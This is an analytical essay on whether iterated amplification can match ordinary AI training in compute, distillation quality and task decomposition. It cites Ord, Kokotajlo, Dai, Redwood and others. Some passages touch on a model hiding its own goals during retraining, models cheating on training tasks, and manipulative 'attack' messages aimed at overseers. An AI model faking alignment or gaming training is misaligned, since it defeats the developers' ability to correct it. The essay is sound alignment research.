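These attempts are long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord took 10,000 tokens as a rough estimate of their length in training on long chains of reasoning around the time of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a competition maths test, and a later version used about 23,000.

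Suppose a developer adds an amplified grader to such a run, meaning that H′ scores each attempt with help from copies of X. Suppose also that running the model over one token takes one unit of compute and training on one token takes three.

1. Writing a 10,000-token attempt costs 10,000 units.
2. Training on it costs 30,000 units, so an ordinary run spends 40,000 units per attempt if checking the result is free.
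3. H′ and the copies of X use 50,000 tokens between them to grade the attempt, which adds 50,000 units.
4. The total is 90,000 units, or 2.25 times the cost of the ordinary run.

An overhead of 125% is far above Christiano's goal of 10%. Meeting that goal would require either limiting the grader to 4,000 tokens per attempt or using the full grader on only 8% of attempts and scoring the rest with a proxy reward model that uses less compute. The second option risks over-optimisation against the proxy.

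The ratio depends on how much the grader reads and writes relative to the length of the attempt. Ord guessed that training on tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two would need attempts of about a million tokens. A 50,000-token grader would add just over 1% to such a run but could look at only a small part of the work. If the grader read the whole attempt once, it would add 25%. If five copies of X each read all of it separately, the overhead would be back at 125%, so sharing one reading matters here as well.

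Counting tokens can understate the cost in money. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that reinforcement learning runs chips at 5 to 20% of their peak speed, against 15 to 35% for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. An appendix gives a range of 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning runs chips more slowly because writing text uses them less efficiently than training on it. An amplified grader mostly writes text. If each written token costs three times as much as in the example, the ordinary run costs 60,000 units and the amplified one 210,000, or 3.5 times as much.

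However, checking the result takes little compute only for tasks like mathematics and code. A rival that trains on bus plans also needs a grader. If the grader writes 10,000 tokens, the rival's compute rises from 40,000 to 50,000 units in the original example, and the overhead of amplification falls from 125% to 80%.

Iterated amplification may also give the model more information per example. A pass-or-fail result gives it at most one bit, even if the attempt took 10,000 tokens. Ord estimated that a model still gets about three bits from each token of text late in pretraining, so X could get up to about 3,000 bits by copying a 1,000-token answer from the amplified system. Ord warns against reading too much into these upper limits, because a model may learn much less and many of the bits concern only the wording. The advantage disappears if the amplified system gives X only a score.

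### How much computation goes on reinforcement learning

An amplified grader increases the computation needed for reinforcement learning but not for pretraining, so its effect on the total depends on how the developer divides computation between the two stages.

Developers publish little about how much computation they use for reinforcement learning. According to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the first reasoning models needed only about 1% more training computation than the models they started from. For o3, the successor to o1, Ord used 10% as an illustration. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point but not quite there.

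Taking the 2.25 figure from the worked example, the effect on total training computation would be:

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Where it might apply | Extra computation for the whole training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | First reasoning models | 1% |
| 10% | o3, in Ord's illustration | 11% |
| 100% | Grok 4, going by xAI's chart | 63% |
| 1,000% | Ten times as much reinforcement learning as the previous row | 114% |

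The same grader would therefore have added almost no compute to a 2024 run, but would add a lot to a run like Grok 4's. The rival's compute also rises steeply. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much.

More recent evidence also points to a large role for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and published Denain and Wu's estimates, explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* that OpenAI prioritized the stages after pretraining because they brought better returns. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement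 learning. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the underlying model.

Ord's analysis also gives a way to estimate how much ability a developer would lose by keeping to the same budget. On the maths test for which OpenAI published curves, ten times as much reinforcement learning raised scores about as much as letting the model use three times as many tokens per answer. In general, increasing training by a factor of k was equivalent to increasing computation per answer by about the square root of k. If each attempt costs 2.25 times as much, the developer can afford only 1/2.25 as many, and could make up for the lost training with about 1.5 times as much computation whenever someone uses the model. In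 Leike's terms, that is a performance tax of 50%.

This estimate is rough. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read the slopes off a few points on a chart whose axis had no numbers, and that better algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more productive. If a factor of k in training were worth the same factor in use, the tax would be 125%. Both figures also assume that X learns as much from an amplified grade as from a reliable automatic check, which nobody has shown for tasks like transit planning.

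However, final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on research and development computation. Denain and Wu estimated their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on things like experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. At those shares, a final run that costs 63% more would add only 6 to 14% to the total. That is close to Christiano's goal, but only if the experiments cost no more than before. Some of the overhead would spread to them, because developers would have to test an amplified training method on smaller models first.

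### One long run or many

Each round of iterated amplification lets X answer questions that are one level of decomposition deeper. In the permutation puzzle, H′ can work out two or three steps without X's help, so X learns those first. X can't learn to answer questions about 32 to 63 steps until it is good at questions about half as many, which depend on still shorter ones.

Mistakes also pass upward from simpler questions to deeper ones. Christiano and colleagues found that X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, which was in turn slightly less accurate on deeper questions than X was one level below. Suppose each deeper answer needs two correct answers from the level below, and nothing else can go wrong. If X is right 99% of the time at the bottom, accuracy is 98% one level up and 53% six levels up. To reach 90% after six levels, X could make only about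 one mistake in 600 at the bottom. X therefore needs enough training to become almost perfect at simple questions before the extra depth is worth much.

The 2018 experiments used two methods to keep the process stable. H returned a question mark instead of an answer whenever the replies were inconsistent or didn't determine an answer, which caught some mistakes before X could learn from them. The amplified system also used an average of X's weights over about the last 1,000 training batches, so that X's training target changed more smoothly. Neither method slowed learning much in puzzles where H's program could recognise an inconsistency. The planner would find it harder to notice that two plausible estimates of passenger numbers rest on different assumptions.

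The number of rounds could be a much bigger problem if each round required a full training run. Christiano illustrates this with an imaginary machine that takes any objective and returns the program that scores best on it. A developer who doesn't care about safety describes the objective and uses the machine once, or a few times. Iterated amplification has no single objective to give the machine, because each version of X helps define the objective for the next. Thirty rounds might therefore require thirty uses. If each use takes the same amount of computation, the total is thirty times that of a single use, not counting calls to H′.

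Christiano saw two ways to avoid this. In one, each model is twice as large as the model that oversees it. If compute is proportional to size, the whole series takes less than twice the compute of the last model alone (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). This works only if copies of a model can reliably oversee a model twice their size. For the imaginary machine, he thought a solution would more likely avoid amplification altogether.

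The other way uses the fact that real training already proceeds in many small steps. The current X can help compute the training signal for the next small change in its own weights, so the developer never has to start again, and the thirty rounds become thirty stages of a single run. The four parallel processes of 2018 worked this way.

Even a single long run has to cover more than the rival's run does. Christiano imagined spending perhaps half of the training on tasks people care about and half on the subquestions that come up in evaluating them. X might get worse at checking timetables as it gets better at designing them, and the mixture of subquestions changes as X improves. For the method to stay competitive, learning to do both must not be much harder than learning to design timetables alone.

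### Training from scratch or retraining a finished model

A developer today can start both X and H′ from a pretrained language model and skip the rounds in which X learns to answer questions that any person can answer alone. In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that starting from a pretrained model creates a problem for every alignment scheme of this type. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align systems built with roughly today's methods.

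The argument starts from a conjecture. The most capable AI will come from the best algorithms, trained towards the best objectives on the best data or in the best environments, and a system that lacks any of these will fall well behind. A developer who wants to use iterated amplification then has two options:

- Train X under the scheme from the start. X gets the best algorithms, but the scheme dictates its objectives and data, so by the conjecture it won't be competitive.
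- Train the most capable system by any method, then retrain it under the scheme. This keeps the ability, but the first stage may produce a system that pursues goals of its own. Such a system might behave as its trainers want during retraining only to keep those goals.

Kokotajlo concluded that a competitive scheme would have to create misaligned systems deliberately and then find a way to align them.

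Hubinger replied that amplification is a bet that learning from language is enough. He thought it probably was, because language contains enough structure to teach high-level thinking and because the first very advanced system would mainly have to help build the next one. Christiano was sceptical that predicting existing text or copying human demonstrations would be competitive, but he didn't think amplification depended on this bet.

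Christiano proposed joint training instead, in which the developer trains an agent and a question-answerer together. Each update affects both, and the question-answerer is supposed to have access to everything the agent has learned. He thought adding the question-answerer afterwards would work less well, because it couldn't use the patterns the agent had learned for its main task, so its answers would be too poor to oversee the agent.

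Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, would have played nearly as well if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that a model only slightly larger than AlphaStar could do both, since it would only have to answer questions about things it already knew. He called this a key premise of the whole project. He also thought training could probably find that model in only slightly more time. Neither he nor Kokotajlo had an experiment that settled the matter.

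Kokotajlo later softened the argument. Retraining the most capable systems is much less dangerous if they are not agents with goals of their own, and Kokotajlo judged that pretrained language models mostly were not. But this update covers only pretraining, the first stage of modern training. A developer who then uses a lot of outcome-based reinforcement learning before applying the safety scheme is again taking the second option.

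Amplification is probably cheapest between the two stages. The developer pretrains X in the usual way, at the same cost as the rival, and uses amplified answers or grades where the rival uses outcomes. This keeps the best data and most of the best algorithms. By Kokotajlo's conjecture, the remaining penalty is any ability lost by changing the objective.

### Calendar time

The extra computation doesn't have to make training take longer, because it can run in parallel. Christiano and colleagues produced answers on a second machine while X trained on the first, and this took the same wall-clock time as supervised learning. A developer with enough chips can do the same even when each answer takes hundreds of calls. The rounds have to run one after another, because X cannot learn to answer deeper questions before the system has good answers to the shallower ones.

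Collecting human answers causes a different kind of delay, because each update to the models must wait for the previous one to finish. If a developer updates the models after every 64 choices, as Asghari and colleagues did, 20,000 choices require about 313 updates. With 64 people working at once, the waiting comes to about 26 hours at five minutes per choice, or six and a half days at half an hour per choice, as might be needed for an experiment plan. If the planner sends back one batch a day, it takes more than ten months. Hiring more people shortens the wait only until there is one person for each choice in a batch.

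H′ can keep producing answers while the planner thinks, so training doesn't have to stop. But the longer the planner takes, the more X trains on an outdated copy of the planner's judgement. Ye and Benton found that a grader that had seen only early work eventually stopped being good enough.

Delays from waiting for people matter more as AI speeds up everything else. If a rival needs 100 days to develop a model and iterated amplification adds 10 days of waiting for people, the delay is 10%. If AI then makes all the other work ten times faster, the rival needs 10 days and iterated amplification needs 20, a delay of 100%.

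Something like this may already have started. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, says that AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models and doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Better models should also make better human predictors, which would leave fewer questions for people to answer.

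Faster research would also shorten the time available to adapt the method. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes reinforcement learning, although a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from better methods, not only from larger runs. Whenever a rival finds a better training algorithm, the developers of an amplified system have to make it work with H′ and the subquestions before they can benefit.

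Few people have put numbers on the total delay. In 2019 a forum user called Ofer did so in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, for a narrow version of the method in which distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever makes that learning safe. Ofer imagined that OpenAI, on a budget of $10 million a year, would need X years to build a generally capable agent as quickly as it could, and asked how long an aligned agent built with iterated amplification would take. (This X is a length of time, not the model.)

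| Time needed for the aligned agent | Ofer's credence that it would take at most this long |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the rival's | 3% |
| 2 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 60% |

The remaining 40% covers an even longer delay or no success. Ofer would have given the aligned agent a 30% chance of arriving within fifty years if the rival needed five.

This is one person's guess, and Ofer knew of no strong evidence either way. The low figures come from Ofer's expectation that supervised learning restricted to forms people could trust would produce much weaker systems than an unrestricted search through possible designs, not from the cost of calling the model many times. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he gave perhaps as much as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign versions of the best reinforcement learning agents of a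 certain type. Ofer's scenario is also out of date, since OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, 500 times the yearly budget in the question.

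## Whether the fast model matches the slow system it imitates

Users ask only X, so the amplified system can take a thousand calls to judge a bus plan without making them wait. Whether the method is competitive in use therefore depends on distillation. Users get the slow system's ability at a fast model's running cost if X can reach the same verdict in one call. But if X keeps only a small part of what the subquestions added, most of the extra training compute is wasted.

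In a 2018 summary of Christiano's scheme, Ajeya Cotra stated the hope that using iterated amplification to train each learned part of an AI would keep the AI aligned with its user while it achieves state-of-the-art performance when someone is using it. Cotra thought it reasonable to expect the trained model to match ordinary reinforcement learning agents in running time and cost, because it is also a learned model and differs only in how it was trained.

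The argument about speed is good, but it doesn't show that the fast model's answers are as good as the slow system's. Cotra's example of a superhuman personal assistant assumed a much more powerful kind of imitation learning than anyone had in 2018.

AlphaGo Zero shows how much weaker a fast model can be than the slow system it imitates. The full program scored 5,185 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, while its neural network alone, without search, scored 3,055. Taken literally, that difference means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The weaker network did no harm in matches, because DeepMind kept the search running, but iterated amplification, as Christiano and Cotra describe it, drops the slow system after training.

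To be competitive, though, X only has to match the rival's model, and a rather poor copy of an excellent teacher might still do that.

### The gap in the 2018 experiments

In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, X always trailed the system it was copying, and its mistakes at one depth held it back at the next. X still learned the puzzles. Training began with permutations of 8 items and moved to a larger size whenever X predicted at least 85% of the stored answers correctly. Its accuracy fell at each increase and then recovered, until it could handle 64 items. X ended up almost as good as a model trained on the true answers.

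The size of the gap also determines whether the rounds keep producing gains. Suppose X gets 100 test questions wrong and the amplified system gets 80 wrong. If the newly trained X makes 10% more mistakes than its teacher, it gets 88 wrong, and after ten such rounds about 28. If it makes 25% more mistakes, it gets 100 wrong again, and the round has produced no gain. The developer can then train X for longer on the same answers, which narrows the gap, or give the amplified system more calls, which increases its lead over X.

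### A copy with its own method

Because X trains only on questions and final answers, it can learn its own method. In the permutation puzzle, H splits 20 steps into two sets of ten. But an item that moves repeatedly through a permutation always returns to its starting point. If it returns after six steps, then 20 steps lead to the same place as two, and a model that learns to use this cycle can skip most of the work.

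Nobody checked whether X found this shortcut, but it must have found some shorter route, because its six layers for reading the permutation and three for answering are too few to follow 63 steps one at a time. Christiano and colleagues also noted that running H's method directly, with every question split all the way down, would have been inefficient for all five puzzles. A copy that kept the decomposition would also have been inefficient.

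A bus planner with thirty years' experience can often see at a glance that a route won't work, and X might learn to do something similar from thousands of carefully worked verdicts. But X's shortcut may agree with the careful method only on the kind of plan it was trained on. If nearly every training plan with more than twelve routes was too expensive for its town, X could learn to judge plans by counting routes. It would then reject a good plan with many routes for a rich city, and the planner would have no list of subquestions showing why.

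### How far ahead the teacher should be

A much better teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters to predict English web text. Each student learned to match its teacher's probabilities for the next token instead of learning from the text itself. They then measured how well each student predicted real text, and fitted a formula that gives a student's score to within about 1%.

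The formula depends on how well the teacher predicts text, but not separately on the teacher's size or the amount of data it saw. For a given student, a better teacher helped up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher made the student worse. As the teacher improved, the student matched it less closely. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and attribute it to a difference in learning ability between the two models, of which a difference in size is only one cause.

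In iterated amplification, the teacher is made of copies of X and a human predictor, so it differs from X mainly in how much computation it uses per answer. Whether the capacity gap also appears here is untested. If it does, a thousand-call system could be a worse teacher than a five-call system, and many rounds with a slightly better teacher, as in the 2018 design, would work better than a few rounds with a far better one.

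The scaling laws are less encouraging for tasks where correct answers exist. With enough data or computation, ordinary training always caught up with distillation. When the developer also had to train the teacher and wanted only one student, ordinary training produced a better model for the same computation. A rival developer with plenty of correct answers therefore does not need a teacher, so any competitive advantage for iterated amplification has to come from tasks that lack correct answers.

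*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an amplification step. Five copies of Qwen3-32B debated each problem, reading one another's reasoning and revising their own, and smaller models then trained on the debates. On average, the smaller models did 4.8% better than before training and slightly worse than the debates they learned from.

Gains averaged 4 to 6% on the kind of problem used in training but only 1 to 3% on other kinds. When the researchers increased the number of debaters to 10 and then 20, a student with 0.6 billion parameters gained nothing more and sometimes got worse, while one with eight billion kept improving by smaller and smaller amounts. When the same student learned from a different kind of group discussion, its score on school maths rose only from 88.17% to 88.53%.

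These students were much smaller than their teachers, but X would not be. Luo and colleagues also used an answer key, which the planner doesn't have, to select the reasoning that led to correct answers.

Groups of copies often do only modestly better than a single copy, which limits how much a fast model can gain by imitating them. In *SMAGDi* (2025), several copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.2% on a test of multi-step questions, against 77.9% for one copy, and 76.4% against 69.4% on a test of general knowledge. The single copy was fine-tuned, while the group had only instructions, so the advantage of working together could be larger than seven points.

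When the student is smaller than the teacher, the gain in speed can justify some loss in performance. *Outcome-Guided Distillation* (2026) describes a driving system whose 78-billion-parameter teacher takes 455 milliseconds per token. The student has eight billion parameters, plus one billion in a part that plots the car's path, and takes 68 milliseconds. Its driving score was 7.240, about 5% below the teacher's 7.639. A car needs the faster system, but a town choosing a transit plan could easily wait for a slower one.

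### What the training examples contain

The choice of training questions affects how well X performs. In the permutation puzzle, an even draw over all step counts from 2 to 63 would have put only 3% of the questions at the shallowest level, and every deeper answer depends on that level. Christiano and colleagues drew the depth first and then the number of steps within it, so each of the five levels got 20%. They could do this because they knew in advance which subquestions H's program would ask. A designer training X on bus plans would instead have to estimate how often the planner will ask about driver shortages.

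The quality of the teacher's answers also matters, and a model's general reputation is a poor guide to it. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested teachers for agents that carry out tasks on websites. On the map site, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 45.4% of the tasks, compared with 78.0% for the older Gemini 3 Pro. Limiting how long the teacher could think made its examples better on all six sites. Longer reasoning may have hurt the teacher's performance, or shorter reasoning may be easier to learn from.

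Removing the reasoning from the examples lowered the web agent's score by 7.9 points. Luo and colleagues similarly found in a pilot study that students trained only on final answers overfitted the training tasks and generalised poorly. This is a problem for the 2018 version, which trains X only on final answers. The obvious remedy is to train X to write out the subquestions and replies before its final answer. X then keeps more of the planner's method, and the planner can read the steps, but each answer takes longer and X has less freedom to find a shortcut.

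### Mistakes the teacher never makes

A student model trained on its teacher's answers practises only in situations the teacher gets into. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice ends up in. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so after one mistake it is continuing a text unlike those it was trained on, and further mistakes become more likely.

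*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the total error can grow with the square of the answer's length. If X has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping at each token and never recovers, then on average about 5% of a 1,000-token answer comes after a slip, compared with about 37% of a 10,000-token answer. Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so this case is pessimistic, but the problem should still show up mainly in long answers.

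On-policy distillation deals with the problem by letting the student write the answer. The teacher then scores each token, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab shows this on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small model treated as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that sent the reasoning the wrong way, but hardly penalised the wrong final answer, which followed from them.

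Results from the developers of Qwen3 show how much this can help. They started with a model that had copied a teacher's answers, and then trained it further in one of two ways:

| Training | Score on AIME 2024, a maths competition | GPU hours for the added training |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

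Thinking Machines Lab obtained a similar saving with an eight-billion-parameter student, which improved from 60% to 70% on the same test after about 77,000 prompts. They estimate that reaching 70% by copying alone would have taken about two million. A teacher the same size as the student did slightly better than one four times as large. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 have also adopted on-policy distillation.

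The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, and a rival needs a strong teacher before it can save anything this way. Iterated amplification produces its own teacher. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a copy of X that has seen the replies to the subquestions will do better than a copy that hasn't. The better-informed copy could therefore correct the other's verdict on a bus plan and mark down the sentence that promises low maintenance costs. Jin and colleagues trained a model in much this way, except that the teaching copy saw a weaker model's critique instead of the replies, and taught a copy that couldn't see the critique. The model improved over successive rounds.

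On-policy distillation has its own weakness, because the teacher has to correct text it would never have written. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports that a teacher's corrections get worse on a student's flawed partial answers, especially long ones, and proposes first training the teacher on such answers. This should be less of a problem when the teacher is a copy of X that can see the replies, since it would have written something similar.

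On-policy distillation may also be unnecessary here. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) combined the skills of several teachers in one student and found that well-tuned copying recovered those skills about as well as on-policy distillation. Earlier work that it cites found no clear advantage for the on-policy method when teacher and student started from the same base model, as X and the copies of X that teach it always do.

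### Students that pass their teachers

In some of the runs by Busbridge and colleagues, the student outperformed the model it learned from. The web-agent paper also mentions a 1.7-billion-parameter student that outperformed its 235-billion-parameter teacher after training on high-quality data.

Part of the explanation is that a student doesn't copy every error. If the planner's judgement varies a little from day to day, X is trained on verdicts that are sometimes too harsh and sometimes too kind, and learns something close to the average. If the planner always underestimates the cost of bridges, X learns that too. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a simple mathematical example with two cases in which the teachers have the same average error of 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the teachers' biggest errors are of a kind the student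 can reproduce.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled questions alone, however many, cannot in general show which case applies, so some correct answers are needed. Their proofs cover only simple linear learners, but iterated amplification clearly faces a similar difficulty. When X and the amplified system disagree about a bus plan, X may have filtered out a mistake or lost something the planner cares about, and there is no correct answer to check against.

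Imitating a weaker teacher can also make a strong model worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a small teacher that scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 to train a larger model that already scored 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the larger model's score to about 50%.

They then tried passing on only what the teacher had learned from reinforcement learning. They compared the teacher's probabilities before and after that training and rewarded the student for tokens that the training had made more likely.

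| Model | AIME 2024 score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1.5 billion parameters (its own reinforcement learning) | 28.5% | 51.3% |
| Student, 1.7 billion | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| Student, 7 billion | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Student, 4 billion | 72.5% | 77.6% |

Reinforcement learning on the small model followed by the transfer also took less computation, about 5,150 GPU hours compared with about 10,240 for reinforcement learning directly on the seven-billion-parameter model. The method gave better results for the same number of training steps. The signal became unreliable on text to which both versions of the teacher assigned low probability. Training on answers of up to 6,000 tokens gave a worse model than training on answers of up to 2,000.

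X could get worse in the same way. Suppose X becomes better than the planner at forecasting passenger numbers, but H′ has learned from the planner to discount surprising forecasts. The amplified system's final answers will then be worse than X's own, and training X to copy them will make X worse. Transferring only the improvement from amplification might avoid this. It might also let a developer run amplification on a small model and transfer the gains to a larger one. Feng and colleagues worked with maths problems that have checkable answers, so both ideas are speculative for tasks like transit planning.

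### What distillation costs and what it removes

Most of the cost of each round probably comes from producing the teacher's answers rather than from distillation. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that copying the gains from reinforcement learning back into the original base model takes very little compute compared with the reinforcement learning itself. Copying what a model learned in pretraining takes more. Redwood was unsure whether anyone could reproduce a base model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a fifth of its training compute. Iterated amplification is the favourable case because X, the fast model, is already pretrained and has to learn only the small improvement its teacher has over it.

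The student learns only the abilities that its training examples demonstrate. Redwood sees this as a possible safety benefit. If a strong model has learned to cheat on its training tasks, the developer can choose the questions it answers, discard the answers in which it cheats and train a fresh student on the rest. The same selection can also reduce performance. If the examples never require a skill, the student may lack it, and the developer may not notice until a user needs it.

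Distillation may also fail to remove unwanted traits. Some bad answers may be too subtle for any filter to catch. Even if every answer is acceptable, the answers may contain enough information about the teacher for the student to develop a similar internal structure, with the same faults. Redwood rates these techniques as mildly to moderately promising.

Copying would become harder if models did more of their reasoning in internal states that nobody can read as text, because a student that sees only the questions and answers would have to work out more hidden processing. Iterated amplification is less exposed to this problem than most methods, at least during training, because its subquestions and replies are already in words.

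### When the model can take its time

In 2018, a fast model was one that answered at once. Reasoning models now write thousands of tokens before they answer a hard question, and users accept the wait. X therefore doesn't have to do the work of a thousand calls in a single quick answer. It can work through several subquestions in writing, or the developer can let it consult copies of itself when someone asks about a bus plan. Training then has to transfer less of the slow system's ability to X, although longer answers also give X more chances to make mistakes.

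The rival can also use more computation. On the 60 maths problems that Jin and colleagues used, counting the best of 16 tries instead of one raised the stronger model's score from 43 to 52 and the weaker model's from 24 to 44. The weaker model with 16 tries did slightly better than the stronger one with a single try. As with best-of-n sampling, the extra tries help only if something can pick out the right answer. For bus plans, the planner or the amplified system has to do this.

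A fair comparison gives X and the rival's model the same amount of computation per answer. Splitting a question among copies gives X no lasting advantage, because the rival's developer can do the same with the rival's model and doesn't have to limit the number of copies to what a planner can follow. If the rival's model is better when each model is called once, it will probably still be better when each is called a hundred times.

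Using the amplified system directly also means making all of its calls for every answer. If an answer takes 100 calls, a town that asks about ten plans a year needs only 1,000 calls a year, which hardly matters. A service that answers a million passengers a day would need 100 million calls a day instead of the fast model's one million, so the developer would be back to relying on the fast model.

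## Whether work split into pieces can match work done whole

X can learn only what the amplified system can do. If the planner and a hundred copies of X judge a bus plan no better than one copy does alone, even perfect distillation won't improve X. Performance therefore depends on the assumption behind amplification, that an overseer who consults several copies does at least slightly better than one copy.

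OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* gives the example of a computer network too large for one person to secure. The person can still split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact, and then split each part again. The part about interactions is awkward because whoever answers it has to know a good deal about both servers and routers.

Christiano and colleagues needed only a small gain in each round, because the gains compound. A gain of ten per cent a round multiplies performance by 2.6 after ten rounds and by 117 after fifty.

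But X has to keep improving at every kind of question the task depends on. Suppose H can split up questions about cost, but not the question of whether passengers will like a route. X will get better at estimating costs each round but no better at predicting what passengers like, and this will limit how well it can judge bus plans. Hubinger's doubt about flashes of insight is an example of this problem. A planner may suddenly see that two half-empty routes would work well as one circular line, and be unable to say where the idea came from. H then has no subquestion to give to a copy of X.

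### What a translator cannot explain

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, developed this doubt in 2018 using the example of translation. A translator learns from many examples how French phrases correspond to English ones, but can use that skill only by reading a sentence and translating it. If H splits a French sentence and gives each word to a different copy, the copy that gets "avocat" can't tell whether it means a lawyer or an avocado. H can ask another copy what the rest of the sentence is about and settle on "lawyer". But translators also do things they can't explain, such as noticing that a phrase sounds stiff, and H doesn't know what to ask to get the same result.

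The obvious remedy is to show the translator the whole sentence, but Christiano avoids this for safety reasons. In *Universality and security amplification*, he worried about attacks, which are messages that make a normally cooperative person stop cooperating. A clever argument might persuade someone to sabotage the project, and ten copies of that person would all fall for it. A very simple question leaves less room for such an argument than a long document does. Developers can also test simple questions in advance. Christiano estimated that ten people could generate two million a year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly generated questions would contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

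He therefore proposed to keep splitting tasks and accept the loss. Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might know no French and could only recommend looking words up in a dictionary. In effect, H would become what Christiano called an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

Whether that is good enough depends on what many copies of this overseer can do together. Christiano asked whether a large enough group could become arbitrarily smart or would get stuck at some level. If it could, developers could in principle record a person's answers to all the simple questions in a table, and a system that only looked up answers there, over and over, could produce behaviour of any sophistication. The group would still lack some knowledge, such as French, but it could learn that from books and experts. Christiano did not prove that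 the group wouldn't get stuck.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argued that the loss goes well beyond skills like translation and extends to corrigibility, which here means roughly being helpful to users while keeping them in control. Before splitting a request, H has to work out what it means and what the user would object to, and people can't fully explain how they do that either. Suppose the mayor asks for a plan that makes the buses cheaper to run. A planner who considers the whole request knows the mayor wouldn't want to strand the nurses who go home on the night bus. A copy asked only which route costs most per passenger will name the night bus. Dai expected an overseer trained on small pieces to take requests too literally, often without noticing that a sentence had a second meaning.

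The system could try to learn these things from outside too, but Dai saw two problems. First, if the small pieces contribute only the ability to follow literal instructions, it is unclear what iterated amplification adds to ordinary machine learning. Second, the outside experts are also people, so showing them large pieces may corrupt their judgement, which the system would then learn from, while showing them only small pieces would miss what they can't explain.

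William Saunders described both designs in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). A high-bandwidth overseer accepts any request in ordinary language and keeps the skills that people can't put into words. A low-bandwidth overseer accepts only inputs from a finite set, which preserves the safety argument. A reply to Dai's post left open whether pieces of some intermediate size would be good enough for both skill and safety.

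In March 2018, in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The first item on his own list of possibly fatal obstacles was that important parts of thinking might be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split safely. Half of the money went to Dai for the post and the discussion around it.

### Which rivals the method has to match

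Christiano replied that he was not trying to solve the translation problem. He wanted aligned counterparts for AlphaZero-style search and for model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards without predicting the results of its actions. Learning from human translators is a different technique with its own risk, that the translators may be a bad influence. He compared it to using an AI design found in a message from aliens. In both cases, a developer has to deal with the source's dangers separately.

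Dai thought this made the comparison too easy, because a competitor could run iterated amplification with larger pieces and get better translations. Dai asked whether it was "cheating" to assume that competitors would not use techniques like this. Dai thought iterated amplification could be aligned if it split tasks finely enough, or match the best systems if it didn't, but not both.

Dai also doubted that anyone could define what iterated amplification has to compete with. A strong reinforcement learning agent can learn to run any computation, including another AI design, so competing with reinforcement learning might mean competing with everything. Christiano answered that he wanted to match the learning algorithm itself, not whatever an agent trained by it might later build. As a test, he suggested asking whether the same problem would arise if a secure human took the AI's place. If it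 would, he considered the problem out of scope.

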